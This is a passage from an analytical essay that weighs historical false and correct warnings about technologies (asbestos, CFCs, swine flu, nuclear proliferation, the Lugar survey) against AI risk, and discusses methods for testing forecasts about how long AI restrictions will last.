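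Bailey also concludes that developers should keep learning by trial and error and that it is too early to regulate. These conclusions don't follow from the three steps unless people can recover from the errors. A warning with a 5% chance of being right is "probably wrong", but a 5% chance of catastrophe could still justify restrictions. And if people are as bad at foresight as Bailey thinks, predictions that AI will be safe deserve skepticism too.

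### Whether AI warnings resemble the old ones

Some people extend the list of failed warnings to trains and electricity. Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad. In 1889 New Yorkers demanded that companies bury their electric wires after a lineman died in public view. But neither group seems to have expected the end of the world. A man in Hawaii did in 2008, when he sued to stop a particle collider that he thought would create a black hole, but physicists explained why it wouldn't.

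Critics of the argument from failed warnings usually reply that most past warnings were vague, concerned local harm, or came from people who didn't understand the technology. By contrast, Geoffrey Hinton and other leading AI researchers have warned that AI could cause human extinction.

This reply answers the examples of trains and the collider, but experts raised some of the old alarms. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* describes the warnings of Norbert Wiener, whose work helped found the field of AI. In 1949 Wiener wrote that machines would do what people asked, not what they ought to have asked. He also predicted mass unemployment, and in 1960 he argued that increasingly capable machines could come to dominate people. Arthur Samuel of IBM answered that a machine has no will of its own. The article treats Wiener's warnings as failed prophecies, but he set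 no date for them.

Nanotechnology is a more awkward case for people who worry about AI. In the early 2000s, some of its advocates warned about arms races and about tiny machines that would copy themselves out of control. Around 2005, one group expected the technology within about ten years. Engineers never came close to building it, and some of the people who gave those warnings now warn of similar dangers from AI.

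Another reply is that some of the alarms people now mock were partly right. The blogger algon33 points out that machines did put textile workers out of work, books did make people memorize less, and coffee houses did help revolutionaries organize. The blogger thinks the benefits were worth it anyway. Whether these warnings came true depends on which version we score. We would count a warning that coffee houses would breed rebels as correct, but not a warning that they would destroy society.

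Some warnings about AI are also too vague to test. The 2023 open letter that Bailey criticizes gave no date or probability for its claim that advanced AI "can pose profound risks", so nobody can count it as a failed or successful prediction. OpenAI's fear of mass propaganda from GPT-2 was at least specific enough to check.

### Harm that came and harm that people prevented

A warning can have four outcomes:

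- The harm came.
- The harm would have come, but people acted and averted it.
- The harm would not have come even if nobody had acted, which makes the warning a false alarm.
- Nobody can tell yet.

Asbestos is a clear case of a warning that proved correct. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that the sharp particles in asbestos dust were injuring workers. Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999, by which time the dust had killed many thousands of people.

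Averted harm is harder to tell from a false alarm, because in both cases nothing terrible happens. Ozone depletion is the best example of averted harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs, and the ozone layer has since begun to recover. We can be confident that this was not a false alarm because scientists measured the damage before the phase-out began.

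Nobody has comparable measurements for the spread of nuclear weapons. When a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for a ban on nuclear tests, he said he was haunted by the feeling that, "unless we are successful", there "may be" ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). This forecast was tentative and conditional, and it was part of the case for a ban. People often quote it as a failed forecast because there were only six or seven nuclear powers in 1975, counting Israel, which has never declared its weapons.

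Within five months, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968. The many abandoned weapons programs on Maas's list suggest that the danger was real. But some countries may have given up their programs because of cost or because an ally protected them. It is still a matter of judgment how much of the difference between 20 nuclear powers and seven was due to the treaties.

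Sometimes people can test a warning by relaxing the precautions. In 1974, biologists with expertise in recombinant DNA called for a pause in research on it, naming specific experiments such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Safety rules later replaced the pause. The US government loosened them from the late 1970s, and no epidemic followed. If the strict rules had been preventing serious harm, loosening them would probably have revealed the danger. The warning therefore looks more like a false alarm than averted harm, although the biologists had said only that the danger was possible.

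### The swine flu that never came back

One of the best-documented false alarms concerns a disease, not a technology. Hansen and Tickner describe it in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain, and one died. The strain was similar to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Health officials feared an epidemic the next winter because every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic, and two theories about flu cycles also pointed to one around that time.

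On 24 March President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, saying he would rather "gamble on the side of caution". One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the advisory committee never properly discussed this. British researchers then gave the virus to six volunteers. Four had minor symptoms, and the researchers concluded that mass vaccination was unnecessary.

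About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the program because of a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome. The disease affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The government later faced more than 4,100 lawsuits.

The vaccine can't explain why the epidemic never came. Four-fifths of Americans weren't vaccinated, and the virus didn't reappear anywhere else in the world that winter. People who took no precautions served as a comparison group, which we don't have for nuclear weapons. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision to vaccinate was defensible given what scientists knew.

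### Experts on weapons of mass destruction

In late 2004 and early 2005 the US senator Richard Lugar asked security experts to estimate the risk of attacks with weapons of mass destruction. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports answers from 85 of the 132 people he approached. The mean estimates for the next ten years were 29% for a nuclear attack anywhere in the world, 33% for a major biological attack by terrorists, 31% for a chemical one and 40% for a "dirty bomb" affecting much of a city. A few very high answers, including four from people who were certain it would happen, raised the mean for a nuclear attack above the median of 20%. Lugar put the chance of at least one attack of any kind at up to 70%.

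By 2015 there had been no nuclear attack, no dirty bomb on that scale and no major biological attack. Predictions about chemical weapons are harder to score. Sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus in 2013, but Lugar had asked about terrorists, and the United States and many others blamed the Syrian government.

The survey's combined forecast implied a 30% chance that none of the attacks would occur. A skeptic who put the combined risk at 5% would have given that outcome a 95% chance. If the decade passed without any of the attacks, the result favors the skeptic's estimate by a little over three to one (0.95/0.30 ≈ 3.2). That is real evidence against the survey's forecast but far from a refutation, and some attacks may have failed to happen because governments improved security.

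The experts' forecasts of how many countries would get nuclear weapons are easier to judge, and they were much worse:

| Period from 2005 | New nuclear states, mean forecast | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.8 | 2 | At most 1 |
| 10 years | 4.0 | 4 | At most 1 |
| 20 years | 7.5 | 6 | At most 1 |

North Korea is the only country that might count as a new nuclear state. It said in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons and first tested one in 2006. Of the 63 people who answered the survey's 20-year question, 60 expected at least two new nuclear states. Tetlock's specialists did better when they judged countries one at a time. In December 2009, when the survey's first five years were almost over, a respondent called its findings pessimistic in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible*.

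*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) collects reactions to Lugar's survey. In one, from 2005, Carl Bialik of the *Wall Street Journal* argued that arms experts tend to overstate risk because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable and can bring them funding. He added that politicians who commission such surveys also want alarming results. Lugar had co-founded the main US program for securing Soviet weapons, and about a third of respondents named that program or one of its aims as the top priority. The forecasts of new nuclear states fit Bialik's explanation but can't prove it, since honest experts could have made the same mistake.

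People who warn about AI may have similar motives. Safety researchers gain influence if the danger is great, and some analysts dismissed Anthropic's restriction of Mythos as marketing. But AI companies also lose revenue when they withhold a model, so their incentives are less one-sided than those of Lugar's experts.

### A bet that Covid left unsettled

The cosmologist Martin Rees tried to make a warning precise enough to bet on. Long Now's *12 Long Bets and Predictions about 02020* gives the terms. Rees predicted that one case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties inside six months, and that those six months would begin by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against the prediction in 2017. According to the blogger Bob Ostertag, casualties would ideally include people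 who needed hospital treatment but exclude deaths that the pathogen caused only indirectly.

Covid was easily large enough. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, cites at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. But Rees would win only if the virus came from a laboratory, and the bet didn't specify how to decide that. Pinker (2024) admits in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet* that the bet was too vague to settle.

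In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win their bet if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 public health agencies had said a laboratory leak was more likely than not. Pinker says they borrowed this test from a Metaculus question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim*. In November 2024 Metaculus forecasters gave this a 2% chance. Ridley checked the list that December and found that none of the agencies had taken that position, and that one, Public Health England, no longer existed. Pinker therefore won under the agreed terms.

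The 2% was a forecast of what agencies would say, not of where the virus came from. Pinker told Ridley he was uncertain but would put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60%, and Rees also thought a leak was the likelier explanation. So both men thought Rees was probably right about the event, though Pinker expected to win.

By contrast, 23 members of a World Health Organization advisory group concluded in June 2025 that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, according to their summary in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*. Although the bet has a winner, Rees's warning is still among those not yet settled.

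### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner's study for the European Environment Agency is the only systematic count of false alarms. They searched the literature for cases that someone had called a false alarm or overregulation, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. A few books by critics of regulation supplied most of the 88 cases. Hansen and Tickner then checked each case against reviews by international scientific bodies or, where there were none, national reviews and journal articles.

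A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the activity didn't pose that risk.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Ozone depletion |
| Scientists still disagree or don't know | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
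| Critics considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

The other three false alarms were swine flu, food irradiation and a corn disease that returned in 1971 but did little damage. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precautions.

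The count discredits the critics' lists, since even ozone depletion was on one of them. It can't show how often warnings are false, because the 88 cases did not come from a list of all warnings. The European Environment Agency's own case studies have the opposite bias. Every case in its first volume (2001) was a warning that people had ignored. The editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. According to PreventionWeb, five stories in the 2013 volume show the benefits of responding quickly.

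The definition also excludes some of the clearest false alarms. Health agencies kept recommending the MMR vaccine despite warnings that it caused autism, so researchers could test the claim, and large studies found no link. Hansen and Tickner leave the case out because they were studying overregulation, but anyone studying how reliable warnings are would want to include it.

The burden of proof also matters, because a warning counted as a false alarm only if there was strong evidence of no harm, which is hard to get. Most studies of mobile phones found no link with brain cancer, but few had followed people for more than ten years, so the case remained unresolved. A risk could count as real even if people had exaggerated it. Acid rain counted as real, although a US government program found damage in certain sensitive forests, such as high-altitude spruce and fir, and not in most others.

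Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticized an earlier version of the study for calling many uncertain risks "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and unproven statistical links as causes. Cox argues that such criteria could hide false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases slightly differently, but stand by their main finding.

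The share of false alarms depends heavily on which cases are counted and how they are classed. Hansen and Tickner's 4 false alarms are 5% of all 88 cases, but 13% of the 32 they classed as either a real risk or a false alarm. If every unsettled case and every case without regulation was also a false alarm, the total would be 47 of 88, or 53%, but that is an upper limit rather than a plausible estimate.

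The four false alarms also provide some evidence about how long mistaken restrictions last:

| False alarm | What the US government did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Saccharin | Required a cancer warning on labels from 1977 | 23 years |
| Food irradiation | Withdrew one permission in 1968 and then approved nothing new | About 15 years |
| Swine flu | Began vaccinating everyone in 1976 | Less than a year |
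| Corn disease | Decided in 1971 to plant more corn | One season |

Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators can quickly notice when they have overreacted. That was true of swine flu, because the winter passed without an epidemic. But it takes many years to show that a sweetener doesn't cause cancer, and the limits on saccharin and irradiation lasted well over a decade. An AI restriction based on a false alarm could last just as long if nobody could agree on what evidence would show that a model was safe.

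### How the choice of cases changes the odds

Suppose we have a list of comparable warnings and want the chance that the next one comes true. Laplace's rule of succession assumes that before we look at the record, every possible success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If s of n warnings came true, the chance for the next one is

**(s + 1) / (n + 2)**

With 20 warnings and none fulfilled, this gives 1/22, or 4.5%. Suppose people averted the harm in ten of those cases. If we leave those ten out because we never saw what would have happened, the chance rises to 1/12, or 8.3%. If we count them as correct about the danger, it rises to 50%.

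| How we treat the record | s | n | Chance for the next warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 warnings, none fulfilled | 0 | 20 | 1/22 = 4.5% |
| Ten were averted, and we leave them out | 0 | 10 | 1/12 = 8.3% |
| Ten were averted, and we count them as correct | 10 | 20 | 11/22 = 50% |
| None were averted, but we add five cases like asbestos | 5 | 25 | 6/27 = 22% |

The first and third rows can describe the same history, but the 4.5% is an unconditional forecast, while the 50% assumes that nobody acts. Someone who cites the 4.5% as a reason to ignore warnings about AI is relying on a record that looks the way it does partly because people took precautions.

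When no warning on the list has come true, the estimated chance that one will also depends on the starting assumption. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption, gives 2.4% for the first row instead of 4.5%. Twenty warnings that did not come true are too few to rule out a fairly high rate. If each had a 14% chance of coming true, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 20 did.

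The rule also assumes that the cases are alike, which no formula can check. Famine forecasts, vaccine scares and warnings about nuclear war have little in common except that people found them alarming. Including only specific warnings from a technology's own experts would make the list more relevant to AI but leave only a few cases. Of those described here, the chemists were right about CFCs, the biologists were probably too worried about recombinant DNA, and the advocates of nanotechnology were wrong about the date.

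### Warnings that nobody could survive to confirm

Russell's warning differs from the others because nobody would be here to record that he was right if a nuclear war had killed everyone before 2000. Any list of extinction warnings that people can read will therefore contain only warnings that did not come true, however dangerous the world has been.

People disagree about how much this weakens the record. Suppose there were 20 occasions on which humanity might have died out. In a dangerous world the chance was 20% each time, and in a safe world it was 1%. Humanity would survive all 20 with a probability of

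- 0.8²⁰ ≈ 1.2% in the dangerous world
- 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% in the safe world

If our survival counts as evidence, it favors the safe world by about 71 to one. The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad supports counting it. A prisoner faces 50 marksmen, and all miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed being killed, but should still suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Someone who read Russell's interview in 1963 could likewise have bet on the outcome, and would have learned something by being alive in 2000.

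People on the other side say that we should take our existence as given, because nobody can ask the question unless humanity has survived. In both worlds, everyone who looks back sees a clean record, so we can't use that record to tell which world we live in. On this view, we have to judge past extinction risk from other evidence, such as how close the world has come to nuclear war.

Russell's readers could have bet on the outcome beforehand. The case for counting survival as evidence is therefore stronger for warnings within living memory than for dangers that came before anyone could have forecast them.

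The dispute over observer selection matters less for warnings about events short of extinction. Plenty of people would still have been around to record a million casualties, a nuclear attack on one city or the spread of nuclear weapons to 20 countries. This is also true of most of the harms people fear from today's restricted models, such as attacks on hospitals. Observer selection could explain why no extinction warning has been confirmed, since nobody would be left to confirm it, but it could not explain a long run of failed warnings about smaller disasters.

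### A dataset that would settle more

Some people who worry about AI have publicly asked for a dataset of past warnings about technology. One suggested paying researchers up to $20,000 to build it within about two months. For each warning, the dataset would record whether the technology's developers also thought it was dangerous, and whether the warning could have withstood scrutiny at the time.

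The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* is a partial model for a dataset that could test the argument from failed warnings. Every contributor to this collection of case studies was asked when the first credible scientific warning came, and what the authorities then did or failed to do. The dataset would need those answers and several others.

The most important choice is how to find the cases. Researchers could list major technologies introduced between, say, 1945 and 2000, draw a random sample, and search the publications of the time for warnings about each one. They would have to choose the technologies and publications before looking at outcomes. This would include forgotten false alarms as well as famous disasters, and harmful technologies that no one had warned about.

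For each warning, the researchers would record:

- the original wording, including any date, probability, size of harm and condition
- who gave the warning, whether they worked on the technology, and what they stood to gain
- what other experts said at the time
- what governments, companies and the public did about it, and when
- what happened where nobody acted, or after people relaxed the precautions
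- how long any restriction lasted, and what ended it

The original wording matters because warnings change as people repeat them. Baxter and colleagues list a 2005 news story whose headline gave a 70% chance of nuclear terrorism within a decade, but Lugar's 70% covered nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks together. Anyone scoring the headline would be scoring a forecast the experts never made. Kennedy's forecast likewise becomes a failure if someone drops the words "unless we are successful".

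People who know the outcome may judge an old warning unfairly, so one team could grade how specific and well argued each warning was, using only documents written by the date of the warning. Another team could judge the outcome. Each team should include people who disagree about AI risk, and the researchers should publish how often members' verdicts differed. Where the predicted harm might have been averted, they could give a probability instead of a definite verdict.

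The dataset would have to be fairly large. If 100 comparable warnings had all proved false, the long-run share of such warnings that come true would be unlikely to exceed about 3%. With only 20 warnings, that limit would be about 14%. The record may not contain 100 specific, expert warnings of catastrophe, but researchers could still use a smaller dataset to compare groups, for example to see whether warnings from a technology's developers came true more often than warnings from outsiders.

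It could also show whether restrictions end sooner when the danger turns out not to exist. Saccharin and food irradiation suggest they may not, but two cases can't establish a pattern.

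## How to test a forecast about decades within a few years

If someone forecasts that AI limits will last until 2046, nobody can score the forecast until that year, and by then governments will have made the decisions it was supposed to inform. But any such forecast depends on a method and on some claims about the next few years, and people can test both sooner.

### Replaying past trends

A hindcast tests a forecasting method on old data. The researcher picks a past date, makes a forecast using only the data available then, and compares it with what happened. Farmer and Lafond did this in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, solar panels and Japanese beer.

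They work out the average yearly change between a technology's cost m years ago and its latest cost, then assume that the change will continue. They use the logarithm of the cost, so a steady percentage fall becomes a straight line. In most tests they set m at 5, and they made every forecast the data allowed up to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in all.

These forecasts go wrong for two reasons. Every year brings random shocks, such as a shortage or a new production process. The cost doesn't return to its old path after a shock, so the shocks add up. If one year's shock has variance σ², the shocks over τ years have variance σ²τ. The estimated trend is also slightly off, because shocks affected the m years of data too. Its variance is σ²/m, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake every year, which adds σ²τ²/m. The total variance of the forecast error is

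**σ²(τ + τ²/m)**

With m = 5, this is 1.2σ² one year ahead and 100σ² 20 years ahead. The typical error is the square root of this, so it grows about ninefold, from about 1.1σ to 10σ.

| Years ahead | Typical error, 3 years of data | 5 years of data | 16 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2σ | 1.1σ | 1.0σ |
| 5 | 3.7σ | 3.2σ | 2.6σ |
| 10 | 6.6σ | 5.5σ | 4.0σ |
| 20 | 12.4σ | 10.0σ | 6.7σ |

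For solar panels, σ was about 0.15. A 20-year forecast from five years of data would therefore have a typical error of 1.5 in the natural logarithm of the price, so the forecast could easily be 4.5 times too high or too low. At the trend rate of about 10% a year, the price would fall by a factor of seven over the same period. Farmer and Lafond could be more precise because they had 33 years of solar data. They put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

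The errors in the real data grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size. One year's shock tends to resemble the last, which the simple formula doesn't account for. There was also some sign that beyond 11 years costs fell a little more slowly than forecast.

The biggest weakness is the choice of technologies. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop. One of those dropped was nuclear electricity, which got more expensive partly because of regulation. A worldwide limit on chips or training could also make AI more expensive. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) warns that extrapolation gets harder when a trend's underlying forces change.

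*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts of technological progress based on how much of a product had been made were only slightly better than forecasts based on the passage of time, and the two usually erred in the same direction.

Adoption may be easier to forecast than cost. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) tested S-shaped growth curves on 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Their central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual figure, even decades ahead and even when a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual spread. But all 120 technologies were mature, so the test leaves out any that stalled early or that governments stopped. Forecasts for a single technology can also be very uncertain. For solar power in 2050, the 90% range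 is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year.

### What a few years of AI data can support

The data on AI costs begin in 2023, so they include only about three yearly changes (m ≈ 3). That is too few for Farmer and Lafond's full method, because the estimate of σ is so poor that the expected squared error becomes infinite.

A forecaster can instead estimate σ from other technologies. Costs that fall faster also fluctuate more, and Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to this relationship. If AI costs fall 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye estimate, the curves give a σ of about 1 or 2. This extrapolates far beyond the data, where the technology whose cost fell fastest, DNA sequencing, became only about 2.3 times cheaper each year.

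Suppose a limit is meant to keep out people who can pay only one ten-thousandth of what a task costs. The natural logarithm of that gap is 9.2. If the cost fell 13-fold each year for ten years, its logarithm would fall by 25.6, which is 16.4 more than needed to close the gap. With three years of data, the typical error at ten years is 6.6σ, or 9.3σ if we double the variance to match the real errors. Using the larger error, the chance that the gap has closed by then is about 96% if σ is 1 and 81% if σ is 2.

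The choice of benchmark matters as much as the shocks. *The Price of Progress* cites one study in which the price of a given level of performance fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level, and another that found an annual fall of 24.5-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. If the price falls 3.23-fold a year, the chance that the gap closes within ten years drops to between 60% and 70%.

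So a price barrier probably wouldn't last a decade if these trends roughly continue, but the same calculation shouldn't be used for 2046. If prices fell 13-fold every year for twenty years, AI would become about 10²² times cheaper, which isn't believable. The formula allows for random shocks around a trend, but we can't use it to predict when the trend will end.

Extrapolating trends works even worse for political decisions. Between 1996 and 2002, the US limit on computer exports to civilian buyers in countries like China rose 27-fold. Someone who extended that trend from January 2002 would have expected a limit of about 1.7 million MTOPS four years later. The actual limit was still 190,000, although computers had kept getting faster.

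When there is no trend to extend, forecasters can compare cases. The National Research Council describes a method in which at least five experts list similar situations and rate how similar each one is. An administrator then turns the ratings into a forecast using a rule fixed in advance, such as adopting the outcome of the most similar case. The fixed rule makes it harder for forecasters to pick whichever precedent suits them. But the method is hard to test on the history of computer exports with experts who already know what happened.

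### Early checkpoints

Another test is to ask forecasters about the next few years as well as the distant future, then see how they did on the early questions. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields about threats to humanity. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

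Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, and how much higher the experts' probability was.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
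| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The ratios measure the strength of the evidence. Someone who thought the two groups equally likely to understand AI progress should have favored the experts by 3.7 to one after the Olympiad result alone. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to one, but the real figure is much lower because the results are not independent. They all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models.

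On climate technology, the forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tons that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000. The tournament's results therefore don't support a simple correction, such as assuming that everything arrives sooner than forecasters think.

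Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts. It may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

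The no-change rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. It is still a fair standard for forecasts about AI limits. Anyone who claims to foresee what will happen to these limits by 2028 should do better than someone who predicts that every current limit will still be in force.

Nobody yet knows whether accuracy on short-range questions predicts accuracy on long-range ones. The institute compared participants' short-range scores with their estimates of several risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, so the best short-range forecasters were about as worried as the others. This doesn't show whose estimates for 2100 are right.

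The next questions will be resolved in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Eight years is still short of decades, but the results would show whether the people who did best after three years were still ahead.

### Questions that nobody can settle soon

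Forecasts about AI policy are often conditional. Suppose forecasters estimate the chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack by 2030 both if governments ban open-weight releases and if they don't. The difference between the two estimates may not be the effect of the ban.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, explain why that is a mistake. In their example, a forecaster believes that mask rules reduce Covid deaths but that governments are most likely to impose them when the pandemic is severe. That forecaster could reasonably predict more deaths with a mask rule than without one.

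The same problem could make a useful AI ban look harmful:

| | Severe danger (20% likely) | Mild danger (80% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a ban | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of an attack with a ban | 30% | 2% |
| Chance of an attack without one | 50% | 4% |

In these made-up figures, a ban on open weights lowers the risk of an attack whether the danger is severe or mild. But most bans happen when the danger is severe, so the chance of an attack is 21% given a ban and 6% given no ban. Someone who took that difference to be the ban's effect would wrongly conclude that the ban more than triples the risk.

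Karger and colleagues would instead ask forecasters to suppose that the government adopts the policy immediately and everything else stays the same. This removes the confusion about why the policy passed, but the question has no observable answer, because nobody sees the same world both with and without the policy.

One solution is to score forecasters on how well they predict each other's forecasts. Organizers divide people with good track records into groups, and each person predicts the median forecast of another group. Closer predictions win larger prizes. If everyone expects the others to research the question carefully, the best strategy is to research it too and give an honest answer.

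In an experiment on questions with known answers, people scored this way were as accurate as people scored on the outcomes, and both groups beat a third group with no such incentive. Karger and colleagues then had groups of superforecasters use the method to estimate how 13 US policies would affect Covid deaths. The groups largely agreed, and the researchers think the resulting ranking holds up well in hindsight.

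The method can fail in several ways. Forecasters asked how many people pandemics will kill over the next century could all answer zero, agree perfectly and collect their prizes without doing any work. Karger and colleagues show that this strategy no longer pays if everyone knows that at least one participant will research the question seriously. A forecaster might also ignore useful information because the other group is unlikely to have it. Large groups reduce that problem. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

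Shared mistakes are harder to fix. A superforecaster who had to predict other superforecasters' views on the Mathematical Olympiad would have done best by answering close to 2%, and would have lost money by giving the result an even chance. Pairing people from different fields would help only if they don't make the same mistake.

The experiment also compared short-range questions, so it can't show that the method works over 20 years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method for long-range scenarios, but argue that better forecasts would be worth having even if the method improved only those looking one to five years ahead. For AI limits, the method is better suited to finding out what careful people expect than to checking whether they are right.

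### Models trained only on old texts

Experts asked to forecast from the viewpoint of 1996 can't forget what they know about the years since. A language model trained only on text from 1996 or earlier could forecast from that viewpoint without this knowledge.

Ordinary models are unsuitable for this test because their training data includes information about the outcome. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes how this happens even when the exact question never appears in the data. For example, text from 2024 contains many clues about whether a country went into recession in 2023. Telling a model trained on that text to ignore the clues doesn't reliably work, according to research that *OracleProto* (2026) cites. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, casts doubt on claims that AI has matched superforecasters when the evidence comes from questions that already had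 answers.

Leaks are also hard to detect. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) studied models that forecast the economy from central bank documents, and found the samples too small for forecast accuracy to reveal a modest leak. A better check is to give the model just a date and ask about an outcome that appears only in later text. In this test, models could identify which years had strong growth.

Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old texts. The largest is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained only on text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answers treat a second world war as unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads.

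Talkie's developers gave the model short descriptions of historical events and measured how improbable each description was according to the model. Descriptions of events after 1930 were more improbable, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s, after which the improbability leveled off. The developers are still working on tests of how the model's forecasting gets worse over longer periods, according to a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*.

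In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens (pieces of words) from 1700 to 1913. They tested it and several similar models on historical events. Under their strict scoring rule, an answer was correct only if it gave the right year and some additional information. A correct answer about an event after a model's cutoff suggests that later text leaked into its training data.

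| Model | Events before the cutoff: strict | Looser rule | Events after the cutoff: strict | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The leaks look tiny partly because the models recall so little. TypewriterLM got only a fifth of the earlier events right, even under the looser rule. If it recalls later events equally poorly, a 0.6% success rate could mean that its training text covered about 3% of those later events.

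Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library records that date every volume of a journal by the year the journal began. They also report that talkie correctly named the US president of 1936. Careful cleaning can remove leaks like these once someone finds them, but attitudes from later years are harder to spot than facts.

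No one has yet published a proper forecasting record for these models, and Luo and colleagues mention one only as future work. The models may also be too weak for a failed forecast to mean much, because a well-informed person in 1930 might have predicted something that talkie missed.

Another problem is that Luo and colleagues list models with cutoffs up to 1963 and from 2000 onward, but none in between. The most useful replays for AI limits would start in that gap, for example with the recombinant DNA pause of 1974 or the computer export limits of 1996. A researcher could ask a model with each cutoff how long the restriction would last, and do the same for dozens of other restrictions. Until someone trains such models, old texts are a promising way to test forecasts of restrictions but provide no evidence about how good those forecasts are.

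### Predictions that would separate the positions

The quickest test is to write down now what different views of AI limits imply for the next two years. Few people on any side have published forecasts this specific, so the entries here are inferences from what each view assumes.

| Check at the end of 2028 | Limits soon fade | A moving limit lasts for decades | A ban on development lasts for decades |
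|---|---|---|---|
| How far open-weight models lag at hacking | Under a year | Could be any length | No open-weight model is above the ban's ceiling |
| Capability thresholds | Dropped, or raised with nothing new restricted | Raised as the frontier advances | Unchanged or lowered |
| Models withheld in 2026 | Public, with few abilities blocked | Public, while newer ones are withheld | Still withheld, with nothing stronger in training |
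| Publishing open weights | Legal in a country with leading developers | Legal, or banned above a level that rises | Banned above a fixed level in the United States and China |
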